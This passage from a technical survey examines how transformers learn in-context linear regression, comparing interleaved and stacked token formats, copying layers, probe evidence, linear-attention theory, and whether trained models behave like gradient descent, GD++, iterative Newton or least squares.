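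How a study counts successes matters too. Dong and colleagues took the best of 40 runs to estimate the lowest error the model can reach. That suits a study of the loss landscape, but it doesn't show how often training works. A model that fails in 39 of 40 runs would count as a success in their experiment, while von Oswald and colleagues might well have described it as one they could not train.

The one-hot codes and restricted matrices could explain the different outcomes, as could the choice of runs. Neither group changed these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. Dong and colleagues' linear-attention layers learned to join pairs, and Lavie and colleagues' single linear layer learned to copy the previous token when copying was its only task, so linear attention itself is not the obstacle. A good next experiment would give the unrestricted linear model one-hot codes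 in one set of runs and larger starting weights in another.

### Copies in a twelve-layer model

Guo and colleagues looked for copying in models closer to practice, with 12 layers, 8 softmax heads per layer, a causal mask and 256 numbers per token. Their prompts contained 41 examples in 20 dimensions, with inputs and labels in separate tokens, and the loss covered every position. The labels were linear in a transformed input:

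```
y_i = w·Φ(x_i) + noise
```

Φ is a small neural network whose random weights are the same for all prompts, while w changes with each prompt. The transformer can therefore learn Φ during training but has to infer w from the examples in the prompt.

This design makes copying easier to locate. A good solution first computes Φ(x_i) in the input's token, which contains x_i. Under the causal mask, the model must then move Φ(x_i) forward to the label's token to combine it with the label. If Φ(x_i) appears in the label's token at a later layer than in the input's token, that suggests the model copied it.

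To find it, the researchers used linear probes, which are ordinary regressions that predict a chosen quantity from the contents of a token after a given layer. They fitted each probe on 2,304 prompts and tested it on 256 others. A low error means that a linear map can recover the quantity from the token.

Φ(x_i) became readable in the input tokens between layers 1 and 5, later when Φ had more layers. It appeared in the label tokens at layers 5 and 6 with higher error, so the copy seems to lose some information. The steps were most clearly separated in a model with a four-layer Φ. That model computed Φ(x_i) at layer 5 and copied it at layer 6. From layer 7 onward, the probe for the ridge regression prediction steadily improved. When Guo and colleagues replaced Φ with simple functions of each coordinate, such as the square, the model computed them within two layers but still copied them only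 in layers 4 to 6.

They also trained models to predict sequences, a task in which no token is purely an input or a label. Here each element depends on the three before it:

```
x_{i+1} = Wᵀ Φ(x_{i−2}, x_{i−1}, x_i) + noise
```

The model needs two rounds of copying. It first collects three elements in one token to compute Φ, then moves the result into the next token, whose label is the element that Φ helps to predict.

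The probes found traces of both rounds. They detected information from the previous element at layer 3 and from the one before that at layer 4. Because a layer can copy an element and multiply it by a matrix in one step, the probes looked for each element after multiplication by its part of Φ's first weight matrix. Later, each token also contained the value of Φ from one position back, but not the values from two or more positions back. The absence of these older values is good evidence for targeted copying, since averaging over earlier tokens would have left them about as readable as the most recent one.

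### The order of events during training

The order of the layers in a trained model doesn't show the order in which they developed during training. Guo and colleagues repeated their probes at three points early in a run of 300,000 steps. After 2,000 steps, the model could not yet compute Φ. After 5,000 steps, the lower and upper layers had begun to differ, and after 10,000 steps the pattern was the same. The errors of the probes for Φ and of the probe for the regression prediction all fell over this period. Three checkpoints are too few to tell whether copying came first.

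Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) followed training more closely in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. Their regression model had about 50,000 parameters and read alternating inputs and labels. They divided its training into stages using the **local learning coefficient**, λ, which describes how much the current weights can change with little effect on the loss. The volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. For a single weight v with loss v², these settings run from −√ε to √ε, so λ is 1/2. The loss v⁴ is flatter near its minimum, and λ is 1/4. They placed the boundaries between stages where the estimate of λ stopped changing for a while.

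The model first learned the best prediction that ignores the examples, which for this task is zero. It then learned in context, and later specialised in the kind of prompts it saw in training. Runs with other seeds went through similar stages. These stages agree with the long plateau in the two-layer experiment, but λ is one number for the whole network, so the stages alone can't show whether a copying layer formed before the layers that use it.

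The order is clearer for discrete matching. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and no feed-forward networks. It learned common word pairs first and longer fixed phrases next. Heads that attend to the previous token formed in the third stage. Induction heads, which depend on the copies made by those heads, formed in the fourth, when the model's in-context learning improved.

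The order seen in text need not hold for regression. In text, knowing the previous token already helps predict the next one, so a model can benefit from copying before any induction head exists. In regression, placing a label next to its input doesn't reduce the error until a later layer multiplies the two. The copying weights and the regression weights therefore each receive almost no useful training signal until the other set has partly formed.

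Such mutual dependence would explain why the loss barely moves for a long time and then drops suddenly. Other explanations are possible, though, because the softmax layer of Lavie and colleagues abruptly learned to copy as its training data grew, and it had no second layer to depend on.

### Tests of whether the model uses the copies

Probes can find information that later layers don't use, so to show that a model relies on its copies, researchers have to change or remove them and observe what happens to the prediction. The available interventions come close to this test but don't fully carry it out.

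Guo and colleagues froze layers 5 to 12 of one of their trained models, "pasted" them onto a new, trainable front end, and used the combination for ordinary linear regression without Φ. With a single transformer layer as the front end, the combination came close to the best possible error. They also tried two front ends without attention. The simpler one used a linear map to place each input and label in its own token. The other also copied x_i into the label's token beforehand.

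Both versions worked reasonably well, and the one with ready-made copies was only slightly better. If the upper layers depended on receiving complete pairs, the version without copies should have failed. It probably worked because the frozen upper layers included layers 5 and 6, where the probes had located the copying, and could presumably still make their own copies. The experiment is strong evidence that these layers can do regression, but it doesn't show whether they can do it without copying.

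Dong and colleagues intervened in a linear-attention model trained on the arrow format. Its first layer joins the pairs and also fills the blank arrow tokens with weighted sums of the examples. Such a sum can serve as an example, as (2, 1) with the label 3 did above. The researchers took the contents of the last arrow token after the first layer and inserted them into a prompt that otherwise held only a query. The predictions were about as good as with one ordinary example.

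That result shows that, under favourable conditions, later layers can use what the first layer gathered. The test used only tasks whose input-to-label matrix has rank one. All labels in a prompt then lie along the same line, so a single example reveals the direction of the answer up to its sign. The researchers also ignored length when they scored predictions. Models trained with and without arrow tokens reached the same error, so the sums in those tokens made no difference to normal performance. The intervention therefore concerns a by-product of the first layer rather than the copies that join each label to its input.

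Xing and colleagues came closer to removing copying by limiting the first layer to averaging, which barely changed the error of a model without position codes. Exact pairs are therefore not required under a causal mask, but the models with position codes had much lower error, which suggests that exact pairs help considerably.

A more direct test would block attention in a trained model from each label's token to its input's token (or the reverse, in a model without a mask) and measure the regression error. Von Oswald and colleagues and Guo and colleagues report no such test. Its absence matters much less for the two-layer model, because the linear second layer cannot obtain the products without the copies. A twelve-layer model can fetch an input again in any later layer, so blocking attention at layers 5 and 6 alone might have little effect even if the model normally relies on the copies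 made there.

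## Which theoretical results still hold when the pairs are split?

Theorems about stacked tokens apply to layers that receive complete pairs. They still hold for separate tokens if an exact, frozen copying layer comes first and the later layers read only the pairs it rebuilds. If the model has to learn the copying layer along with the later layers, the results about how training proceeds no longer apply, and neither do most results about the lowest possible error.

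### Why the stacked model can be solved

A linear-attention layer on stacked tokens is easy to analyse because its prediction depends on the weights in a very simple way. Bai and Huang fix the value matrix at the identity and merge keys and queries into one trainable matrix W. Let W_11 be its upper left d × d block and W_21 the first d entries of its last row. Then

```
prediction = (1/n) [ (Σ y_i x_iᵀ) W_11 + (Σ y_i²) W_21 ] x_query
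```

Each prompt thus supplies d(d + 1) numbers, and the prediction is a weighted sum of them. In the running example, these numbers are 0, 1.5, 0, 0.5, 0 and 2.5. Training the layer is therefore an ordinary linear regression in which every prompt is one data point. If σ is the list of weights, gradient flow follows

```
dσ/dt = b − A σ
```

where A and b are averages over the training prompts. Each eigenvector of A approaches its final value exponentially, at a rate equal to its eigenvalue, so a single matrix decomposition gives the whole training curve. With 20 dimensions, the layer has 420 relevant weights. If there are only 210 training prompts and no penalty on the weights, at least half the eigenvalues are zero, and training never changes the weights in those directions.

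Because the sums ignore the order of the examples, the number of weights doesn't grow with prompt length. For long prompts, the perfect solution has W_21 = 0, which makes the prediction linear in the labels. Since the labels are linear in w, the average squared error depends on the task distribution only through the covariance of w.

If the inputs and tasks have no preferred direction, a single number is enough. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, show that training from zero then keeps the weight matrix at γI. For one layer, noiseless labels and many dimensions, with α = n/d, their equation becomes

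```
dγ/dt = 1 − (1 + 1/α) γ
```

The final value is γ = α/(1 + α), which leaves a fraction 1/(1 + α) of the error. This agrees with the formula (d + 1)/(n + d + 1) for one gradient step. Bordelon and colleagues print (1 + α)⁻² instead, which must be a slip, because for α = 0.5 it would give one layer an error of 0.44, below the 0.5 they give for infinitely many layers.

Training keys, queries and values separately makes the equations nonlinear, but the data still enter through the same sum. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) sets the blocks that would mix inputs with labels to zero at the start, which reduces the prediction to

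```
prediction = (v/n) x_queryᵀ Q Kᵀ Σ y_i x_i
```

Here v is a number and Q and K are d × d matrices. Zhang, Singh, Latham and Saxe (2025) studied the training dynamics of linear attention in this regression task. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* cites their work and that of Zhang and colleagues for the equivalence between training such a layer and training a one-layer network on these sums.

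### What splitting the pairs adds

Bai and Huang's method also works for a single layer on interleaved tokens, but it solves a useless problem there, because the best such layer predicts zero without the sum Σ y_i x_i.

A second layer makes the algebra much harder. One linear-attention layer multiplies three token entries, one each from a key, a query and a value. The next layer multiplies three outputs of the first, so the prediction can contain products of nine token entries. Its average squared error involves products of up to 18 entries, compared with six for one layer. The prediction is also a polynomial of degree eight in the merged matrices P W_V and W_Kᵀ W_Q, up from degree two for one layer.

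Exact copying would remove most of this complexity. It multiplies each data entry by two entries of position codes, so at most three of the nine factors are data, as in the stacked model. A theory of training must still include the other terms, because they remain until the copying layer has formed.

Position codes add many more weights. With 20 dimensions, 40 examples and one-hot codes, each merged matrix has 102² = 10,404 entries, and the number grows with prompt length.

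The codes also weaken the symmetry between examples. Swapping two complete pairs still leaves the task unchanged, but the model can now treat the first pair differently from the seventh. A symmetric solution may exist, as in Dong and colleagues' Theorem 1, but a proof about training has to show that the model reaches it when its starting weights lack that symmetry.

With separate tokens, training can also begin with a long plateau. The exponential curves of the reduced stacked model don't describe this plateau, because learning in the equation for γ above is fastest at the start, when γ = 0.

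Much of what is known about training on separate tokens therefore comes from experiments. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, for example, trains a two-layer model with 2.65 million parameters and tracks its predictions instead of solving for its weights.

### Recent theories after a perfect copying layer

The proofs of the following theories all assume paired tokens. The last column assumes a frozen copying layer and a later layer that reads only the rebuilt input and label slots.

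| Theory | Format and depth | Main result | Does it hold after perfect copying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* | stacked, one linear layer | error formulas for many dimensions and limited task diversity | yes |
| Bordelon and colleagues | stacked, any number of linear layers with shared weights | when extra depth reduces the error | yes, if the copying layer is separate and there is no causal mask |
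| *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* | stacked, one linear layer | a gradient step projected onto the directions that tasks use, plus two noise terms | yes |
| Letey and colleagues (below) | stacked in effect, one linear layer | correlated examples act like a shorter prompt | yes |
| Bai and Huang | stacked, one linear layer | exact training curve for a finite set of prompts | yes |
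| He and colleagues (below) | stacked, one softmax layer with several heads | positive and negative heads combine into a gradient step | only if leftover tokens don't distort the softmax |
| *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* | stacked, one softmax layer | long prompts make softmax attention behave like linear attention | same condition |

In linear attention, the leftover tokens add nothing to the sum and only change its scale, because the prompt has more tokens. The one-layer results in the table therefore still hold.

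Bordelon and colleagues show that depth alone doesn't make a model unsolvable. Their layers share one matrix Γ and write only to the label slot, so L layers perform L preconditioned gradient steps on unchanged inputs:

```
prediction = (1/Ln) x_queryᵀ Γ Σ_k (I − SΓ/L)^k Σ_i y_i x_i
```

Here k runs from 0 to L − 1 and S is the average of x_i x_iᵀ. If every prompt has the same input covariance, extra layers help only when prompts are short. If the covariance rotates randomly from prompt to prompt, extra layers help at any prompt length, because no fixed Γ can correct for all the rotations.

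Adding layers can increase the error caused by an unfamiliar input distribution. If a model is trained on long prompts with one covariance and then receives inputs twice as large, the error in its effective weights is 3 times the size of the true weights with one layer and 9 times with two.

To train efficiently, Bordelon and colleagues put several zero-label queries in each prompt and mask them so that they don't affect one another. If inputs and labels were separate tokens, the copying layer would also have to leave these queries' label slots at zero.

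Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, write their prompt as x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2 and so on, which looks like the interleaved format. However, their predictor uses the sums Σ y_i x_i and Σ y_i², so the pairing is already complete. They find that n correlated examples with an independent query are worth

```
n_eff = n (1 + ρ)/(k_2 + ρ)
```

independent ones. Here ρ is the noise variance, and k_2 is found by adding up each example's squared correlations with all examples, including itself, and averaging the totals. Independent examples have k_2 = 1. If neighbouring inputs have a correlation of 0.61 that falls exponentially with distance, 40 noiseless examples are worth about 19. The formula assumes many dimensions and correlations that span only a small part of the prompt. It doesn't cover any effect of the correlations on learning to copy.

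Softmax attention is less forgiving of leftover tokens. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained heads from random weights and found that they formed positive and negative groups. For two heads with small key-query weights ω and −ω, the difference between their outputs is approximately

```
(2ω/n) Σ y_i (x_i − x̄)·x_query
```

where x̄ is the average input. This is a gradient step on centred inputs. In the running example, the sum is −0.5, so the prediction now has the correct sign.

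Suppose a copying layer leaves one complete token and one empty token for each example. Softmax gives the empty tokens a share of the attention, so the two heads subtract only half of x̄. The sum becomes 0.25, which again has the wrong sign. If both tokens contain the complete pair, as in Dong and colleagues' construction, each pair's attention is divided between two identical copies, so the result doesn't change. Masking the empty tokens would also work.

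*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* treats the prompt as a probability distribution over input–label pairs. This works because order does not matter when every token is a complete pair. If inputs and labels are separate tokens without position codes, this description still includes the distributions of inputs and labels, but not which label belongs to which input.

### Sequences with ready-made and plain tokens

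*How do Transformers perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (Sander, Giryes and colleagues, 2024) compares ready-made pairs with plain tokens in sequence prediction. Each sequence follows the rule s_{t+1} = W s_t, where the matrix W preserves vector lengths and differs between sequences. The model has to predict the next element at every position.

The proofs assume that all the matrices W commute. In suitable coordinates, each W then multiplies coordinate i by a complex number λ_i of absolute value one. The first element of each sequence is a vector of ones, so the model has to infer these multipliers from the later elements.

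Their **augmented tokens** have the form (0, s_t, s_{t−1}), so every token contains an input and its label. Each block of weights is a multiple of the identity. The best single head then computes

```
prediction = η Σ_t s_t (s_{t−1}·s_T)
```

where T is the current length and the dot denotes the complex inner product. This is one gradient step from W = 0, with each neighbouring pair as an example. The best step size for one length is 1/(T + d − 1), but the model has to use the same η for every length up to T_max. For large T_max, the optimum is about 3/(2T_max), which is 50% too large for the longest sequences.

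With **plain tokens**, each token is s_t. The model has several heads with diagonal weights and a trainable table of position scores. Sander and colleagues prove that such a model can reach zero loss only if it has at least d heads and takes values only from the last token. In each coordinate, a zero-loss model multiplies s_T by the complex conjugate of s_{T−1} to get the multiplier λ_i, then multiplies s_T by λ_i to predict the next value. For instance, if a coordinate moves from 1 to the imaginary unit i, its multiplier is i and the next value is −1.

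When W consists of ordinary rotations in separate planes, d/2 heads are enough. Each head can use a trigonometric identity:

```
s_{T+1} = 2 cos θ · s_T − s_{T−1}
```

For unit vectors, the dot product of the last two elements is cos θ. A 60-degree rotation moves (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.87). Since 2 cos θ = 1, the next element is (0.5, 0.87) − (1, 0) = (−0.5, 0.87).

| | Augmented tokens | Plain tokens |
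|---|---|---|
| Heads | one | at least d, or d/2 for rotations |
| Source of order | the previous element in each token | position scores |
| Part of the sequence used | every neighbouring pair | the last two elements |
| Mechanism | one gradient step | a ratio or a trigonometric identity |
| Best loss | above zero | zero |

One layer can succeed with plain tokens here because the attention update starts from s_{T−1}, whose label is the next token, s_T. An attention score can therefore multiply an input by its own label. A regression query has no known label, so this shortcut isn't available.

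The number of heads, as well as the token format, can contribute to the difference in error. Suppose the augmented model also had d heads, each restricted to one coordinate. The sum for coordinate i would then be ηTλ_i^T, which is exactly right at any one length if η = 1/T. The extra heads can therefore explain the exact predictions. The plain format makes the model find a pair through its position scores, and it uses the most recent one. One pair is enough for noiseless sequences, but with noise, averaging over many pairs would probably be safer.

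The plain-token proof also requires some unusual choices: diagonal weights, no residual connection, and a prediction read from the second-to-last token, which the researchers acknowledge is not standard practice. In one-dimensional experiments, adding a softmax prevented the model from learning the exact rule.

Sander and colleagues also tested matrices that don't commute. With augmented tokens, the first linear-attention layers were competitive with gradient descent, but from three layers onward, gradient descent with the same number of steps had errors orders of magnitude lower. A full transformer with softmax and feed-forward networks outperformed gradient descent. With plain tokens, extra heads helped significantly only after the researchers duplicated each token's contents. They leave explaining why to future work.

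### How much work the tokens do

Token formats differ in how much of the calculation the researcher does before the first layer. The table lists them from least to most.

| Token contents | Work left for the model |
|---|---|
| Inputs and labels in separate tokens but the same slots | tell labels from inputs, match them, multiply and add |
| Interleaved tokens with separate slots | match labels to inputs, multiply and add |
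| Interleaved tokens with one position code per pair | bring matching tokens together, multiply and add |
| Stacked or augmented tokens | multiply each label by its input and add |
| Tokens that contain y_i x_i | add |

Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, use the last of these formats for classification with labels +1 and −1. Each example token contains z_i = y_i x_i, and a final token contains a weight vector θ. One softmax layer can then perform the update

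```
θ ← θ + α Σ_i a_i z_i
a_i = exp(−θ·z_i) / Σ_l exp(−θ·z_l)
```

This is exactly one step of normalised gradient descent, which divides the gradient by the current loss. The loss is the average of exp(−θ·z_i), so the examples that θ classifies worst get the most weight.

Zhang and Cao argue that this format doesn't restrict the input, because an embedding layer can make z_i from a stacked token. Their Lemma A.1 gives the weights. If M is the largest allowed size of an input entry, the network computes the following for each entry x:

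```
ReLU(x + My − M) − ReLU(−x + My − M)
  − ReLU(x − My − M) + ReLU(−x − My − M)
```

For y = 1, the second line is zero and the first gives x. For y = −1, the first line is zero and the second gives −x. So the network uses the label to select x or −x, and doesn't multiply x by arbitrary labels. With M = 1, x = 0.5 and a label of 3, it returns 1 instead of 1.5. A larger network could approximate the product for a limited range of real labels, but Lemma A.1 doesn't cover regression.

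The embedding layer also acts on each token separately, so it can multiply x_i and y_i only if they are in the same token. It can turn the stacked format into the pre-multiplied one, but with interleaved tokens, attention would first have to bring x_i and y_i into the same token.

For regression, multiplying each input by its label in advance also discards information. The running example's tokens become (2, 0) and (1, 1), which sum to (3, 1), and the first gradient step is an average of these tokens. But (2, 0) could come from the input (1, 0) with label 2, which requires w_1 = 2, or from the input (2, 0) with label 1, which requires w_1 = 0.5. Later gradient steps and least squares depend on which case holds, but classification with the exponential loss doesn't, because that loss depends only on the products.

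### What a theory of ready-made pairs can explain

The main argument for stacking is that it isolates the regression stage, so researchers can calculate how correlated examples, limited task diversity or extra layers affect the prediction without also explaining how the model found the pairs. These calculations remain useful for a model that reads text-like prompts if its later layers receive accurate pairs.

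Sander and colleagues object that nothing guarantees that a transformer's first layer will concatenate the tokens into pairs. Their own two-head copying layer, in which one head selects the current element and the other selects the previous one, shows that a transformer can form the pairs, but not whether training finds those weights or how long it takes.

The lowest possible error can also change when both layers are trainable. The first layer may do more than copy, as in Dong and colleagues' half-step, so a theorem about the best single regression layer doesn't establish which two-layer model is best.

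A theory of the whole process would have to start with separate tokens and untrained weights in both layers, and follow the regression layer while it receives incomplete or mixed pairs. Dong and colleagues' Theorem 1 includes the copying weights but does not describe training.

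## What algorithms have studies found under each format?

Studies with interleaved tokens mostly report predictions close to least squares, or to ridge regression when the labels contain noise. Studies with stacked tokens mostly report gradient descent or a refinement of it. But the two groups also tend to differ in architecture, loss and tests.

Both formats also have exceptions. The two-layer interleaved model of von Oswald and colleagues reached the same loss as one gradient step, and two recent papers describe small linear-attention models that compute least squares from stacked tokens.

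### Error on ordinary prompts

Garg and colleagues trained a GPT-2 style transformer with 12 layers, 8 heads and 9.5 million parameters on interleaved, noiseless prompts in 20 dimensions. They used an every-position loss and divided the squared error by 20, so a model that always predicts zero scores 1. The figures below for one gradient step come from the formula (d + 1)/(n + d + 1).

| Predictor | Error with 20 examples | Error with 40 examples |
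|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 1 | 1 |
| One gradient step, best step size | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Trained transformer | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
| Least squares | 0 | 0 |

These errors rule out a single gradient step, but they are weaker evidence against gradient descent with many steps. By a rough estimate from the typical eigenvalues of XᵀX, a few dozen plain steps would reach an error of 0.0006 with 40 examples. With 20 examples, some eigenvalues are close to zero, so reaching 0.02 would take around a thousand steps. The larger error, at 20 examples, is therefore the stronger evidence against plain gradient descent.

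Garg and colleagues also measured how the prediction changes when the query changes slightly. With fewer examples than dimensions, the gradient of the prediction with respect to the query pointed in nearly the same direction as the part of w that the examples determine. If the running example had only its first pair, that part would be (2, 0), the same vector least squares gives, because the input (1, 0) contains no information about the second weight. The error also grew little when they doubled the query or shrank it by a factor of up to 16. All the candidate algorithms are linear in the query, so this scaling test can't distinguish between them, but it does show that a network with many nonlinear parts had learned to behave almost linearly.

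### Implied weights

Besides comparing predictions directly, Akyürek and colleagues kept the examples in a prompt fixed, collected the transformer's predictions for many queries and fitted a weight vector to them. If these **implied weights** agree with those of a textbook algorithm, the transformer and the algorithm fit nearly the same linear function to the examples.

Their main model had 16 layers, 4 heads and 512 numbers per token. They trained it with an every-position loss on interleaved prompts of 40 noiseless examples in 8 dimensions. On both measures, it was much closer to least squares than to nearest neighbours or to either gradient method, which were a single gradient step and one pass through the examples with a step on each. The squared difference from least squares, divided by the dimension, was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples.

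The match included prompts with fewer than 8 examples, where the least-squares solution is the shortest weight vector that fits the examples. Gradient descent from zero weights converges to the same vector, because every step adds a combination of the inputs. The implied weights therefore identify the solution that the model reaches, but they can't show whether it uses the closed-form formula or an iterative method run to convergence.

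With noisy labels, the transformer moved from least squares to ridge regression. If the noise has variance σ² and the true weights have variance τ², the best possible predictor is ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ². Akyürek and colleagues varied σ² and τ², and the λ that best matched the transformer was always σ²/τ². For instance, with σ² = 0.25 and τ² = 1, the best prediction in the running example is −0.41 instead of −1. A study that reports ridge regression and one that reports least squares may therefore have found the same behaviour at different noise levels.

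### Depth and width

Akyürek and colleagues also varied the model's depth using noiseless data, retuning the width and number of heads for each depth. They averaged the differences over prompts with fewer examples than dimensions.

- Models with one layer were closest to one gradient step.
- Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression.
- Models with eight or more layers were closest to least squares.

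The one-layer match was poor in absolute terms, as they point out. A single layer has great difficulty combining inputs and labels from separate tokens, and a model that has learned nothing predicts zero. The algorithm closest to such a model is the one that produces the smallest weight vector. In the running example, the squared length of that vector is 5 for least squares, 1 for ridge regression with λ = 1 and 0.625 for a gradient step with η = 0.5. A model could therefore be closest to gradient descent without doing gradient descent at all.

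Matching ridge regression also doesn't prove that a model applies a penalty, because a penalty doesn't improve predictions on noiseless data. Ridge regression and gradient descent that stops early both underestimate the weights in directions with small eigenvalues. A model with two to four layers may therefore look like ridge regression because it has too few layers for an iterative method to converge.

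Narrow models showed a similar progression. To come close to ridge regression, a model needed at least 16 numbers per token for 8-dimensional inputs and at least 32 for 16-dimensional inputs. The paper's own construction for ridge regression needs far more, since its width grows with the square of the input dimension.

In a separate test in 4 dimensions, trained probes could recover the vector Xᵀy from the tokens around layer 7 and the least-squares weights around layer 12. Small neural networks recovered both better than linear probes did. This order fits both gradient descent and the closed-form solution, since both start from Xᵀy, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

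### Progress from layer to layer

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* compares a transformer's intermediate and final predictions with the successive steps of a textbook method. The researchers trained the model in the same way as Garg and colleagues, froze it and fitted a new linear readout for each layer to obtain that layer's predictions.

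One of these methods was **iterative Newton**, which approximates the inverse of S = XᵀX without dividing. It starts from M_0 = αS and repeats

```
M_{k+1} = 2 M_k − M_k S M_k
w_k     = M_k Xᵀy
```

If R_k = I − M_k S is the remaining error, the next one is R_k². A direction with a remaining error of 0.1 goes to 0.01 and then to 0.0001. (The researchers give α as 2 divided by the square of the largest eigenvalue of S. With exactly that value, the method loses the corresponding direction, so α has to be smaller.)

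Gradient descent multiplies the error in each direction by a fixed factor, so each further Newton iteration is worth twice as many gradient steps. In the running example, with α equal to 1 divided by the square of the largest eigenvalue and gradient steps of size η = 1, the comparison is:

| Newton iterations | Prediction (correct: −1) | Gradient steps for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.897 | 13 |
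| 8 | −0.993 | 26 |
| 9 | −0.99997 | 52 |

For each layer, the researchers looked for the number of iterations whose errors had the pattern most similar to that layer's errors. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some single layers corresponded to hundreds of steps. From layer 3 to layer 8, the error fell at an accelerating rate, and the last layers roughly matched least squares. Comparing implied weights led to the same conclusions.

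They repeated the experiment with inputs whose variance was 100 in half the directions and 1 in the other half. The directions changed from prompt to prompt, so no fixed preconditioner could correct for the unequal variances. The transformer matched about 21 Newton iterations, as many as for uncorrelated inputs, whereas gradient descent needed 2,000 steps. This is better evidence against plain gradient descent than the first experiment, because gradient descent and Newton's method differ much more on such data.

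The researchers don't claim that the transformer runs iterative Newton. BFGS, another method that estimates curvature as it runs, also advanced in step with the layers. The researchers' similarity measure compares the directions of the error vectors but not their sizes, so the trend across layers is more informative than the match at any one layer.

Each new readout is also a linear probe, so the later layers may not use the information it extracts. Training did not require the original network to produce a prediction at layer 5.

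The researchers prove that a transformer with k + 8 layers can carry out k Newton iterations, one per layer, if attention uses ReLU instead of softmax and has no causal mask. The trained model progresses faster, at three iterations per layer. Newton's method starts slowly, and in the running example it takes five iterations to halve the error in the weaker direction. A trained model can adapt its coefficients to the data it sees and skip some of this work. "Three iterations" therefore probably describes how much progress a layer makes, rather than how many operations it performs.

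### GD++ can be as fast as Newton's method

GD++ is the refinement of gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues found in stacked linear-attention models. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, prove that it can converge as quickly as iterative Newton. Let κ be the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX divided by the smallest, and ε the relative error allowed. Up to constant factors, the methods need this many steps:

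```
plain gradient descent:      κ log(1/ε)
iterative Newton and GD++:   log κ + log log(1/ε)
```

For κ = 100 and ε = one in a million, the first expression is about 1,400 and the second about 7.

GD++ is fast because each layer changes every eigenvalue from λ to λ(1 − γλ)². If all eigenvalues lie between 0.9 and 1.1, then γ = 1/3 moves them to between 0.441 and 0.445, less than 1% apart. Another such layer brings them within 0.01% of each other, and a single gradient step can then remove almost all the error.

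Vladymyrov and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation for the Newton-like progress in deep transformers. The theorem establishes only that suitable settings exist, not that those transformers use GD++. It does mean that findings of "gradient descent" and a "second-order method" can both be correct when "gradient descent" refers to GD++.

### Stacked tokens with different noise levels

Vladymyrov and colleagues also trained stacked models on a harder task, in which each prompt had its own noise level σ that the model was not given. Each prompt had 20 examples in 10 dimensions. In most experiments, σ was uniformly distributed between 0 and a maximum, and they tried maxima up to 7. The models had one to seven layers of single-head linear attention, and the loss was computed on the final query. The query token had a label of zero, and the other tokens could not use it.

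The right penalty now changes with every prompt. For 20 uncorrelated examples, ridge regression roughly multiplies the least-squares weights by 20/(20 + σ²). That factor is 0.95 for σ = 1, 0.69 for σ = 3 and 0.44 for σ = 5. The researchers compared the models with three versions of ridge regression:

- **Constant:** the same penalty for every prompt, tuned for the task.
- **Adaptive:** a penalty estimated from how badly least squares fits the examples in the prompt.
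- **Tuned adaptive:** the same estimate with a cap and a correction factor, both tuned for the task.

With four layers, the linear transformers beat adaptive ridge regression when the maximum σ was 4 or more. With five or more layers, they matched or beat tuned adaptive ridge regression. Models restricted to GD++ did about as well as ridge regression with a constant penalty, however many layers they had.

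Most of the improvement came from a few extra terms. When Vladymyrov and colleagues allowed only diagonal weight matrices, each layer had four effective parameters:

```
x_j ← x_j + ω_xx (Σ x_i x_iᵀ) x_j     + ω_xy y_j (Σ y_i x_i)
y_j ← y_j + ω_yx (Σ y_i x_i)·x_j      + ω_yy y_j (Σ y_i²)
```

GD++ uses only ω_xx and ω_yx. The ω_yy term rescales all labels by an amount that depends on Σ y_i², which grows with the noise. In this task, the sum is about 220 for σ = 1, 380 for σ = 3 and 700 for σ = 5. A negative ω_yy therefore shrinks predictions more in noisy prompts, as ridge regression does. The ω_xy term changes the inputs so that the next gradient step is smaller when a line fits the examples poorly.

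The algorithm is still a form of gradient descent, but it takes its step size and scale from the prompt. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that in any such model, with or without the diagonal restriction, the query's label slot always contains a weight vector multiplied by x_query. The examples can affect that vector in complicated ways.

The comparison with ridge regression covers only error, so it doesn't show that the predictions agree on each prompt. One result illustrates why this matters. When the noise level σ in training was either 1 or 3, models with full matrices had lower error than diagonal ones at those levels but did worse at levels absent from training.

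### Closed-form least squares with linear attention

*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) and *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) both report least squares from stacked tokens. The second paper adds the mask that keeps the query out of the sums. Both concern a line with an intercept and a single input variable, so the solution requires dividing by one number, the variance V of the inputs, instead of inverting a matrix.

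Linear attention only multiplies and adds, so it can't divide. Hagiwara's models also contain **layer normalization**, a standard part of transformers that subtracts the mean from a token's entries and divides the result by their standard deviation.

Hagiwara constructs the weights by hand for two layers with four numbers per token. The first layer subtracts the average input and label. The second computes V and the covariance C and produces, before normalization, the four entries

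```
V,   C(u − x̄)/(K√2),   −C(u − x̄)/(K√2),   −V
```

where u is the query and K is a very large constant. The middle entries are so small that the standard deviation is almost exactly V/√2. Dividing by it turns the second entry into C(u − x̄)/(KV), and the output weights remove K.

For example, the points (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 5) and the query 10 give V = 2/3, C = 4/3 and u − x̄ = 8. With K = 1,000, the second entry is 0.0075 and the standard deviation is 0.471. Dividing the second entry by the standard deviation gives 0.016, and multiplying by K gives 16. Adding the average label of 3 gives 19, the correct value on the line y = 2x − 1.

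The construction makes no assumption about the distribution of the inputs, the true line or the noise, but it needs the inputs to vary and K to be large compared with the data. The version without a mask also needs long prompts.

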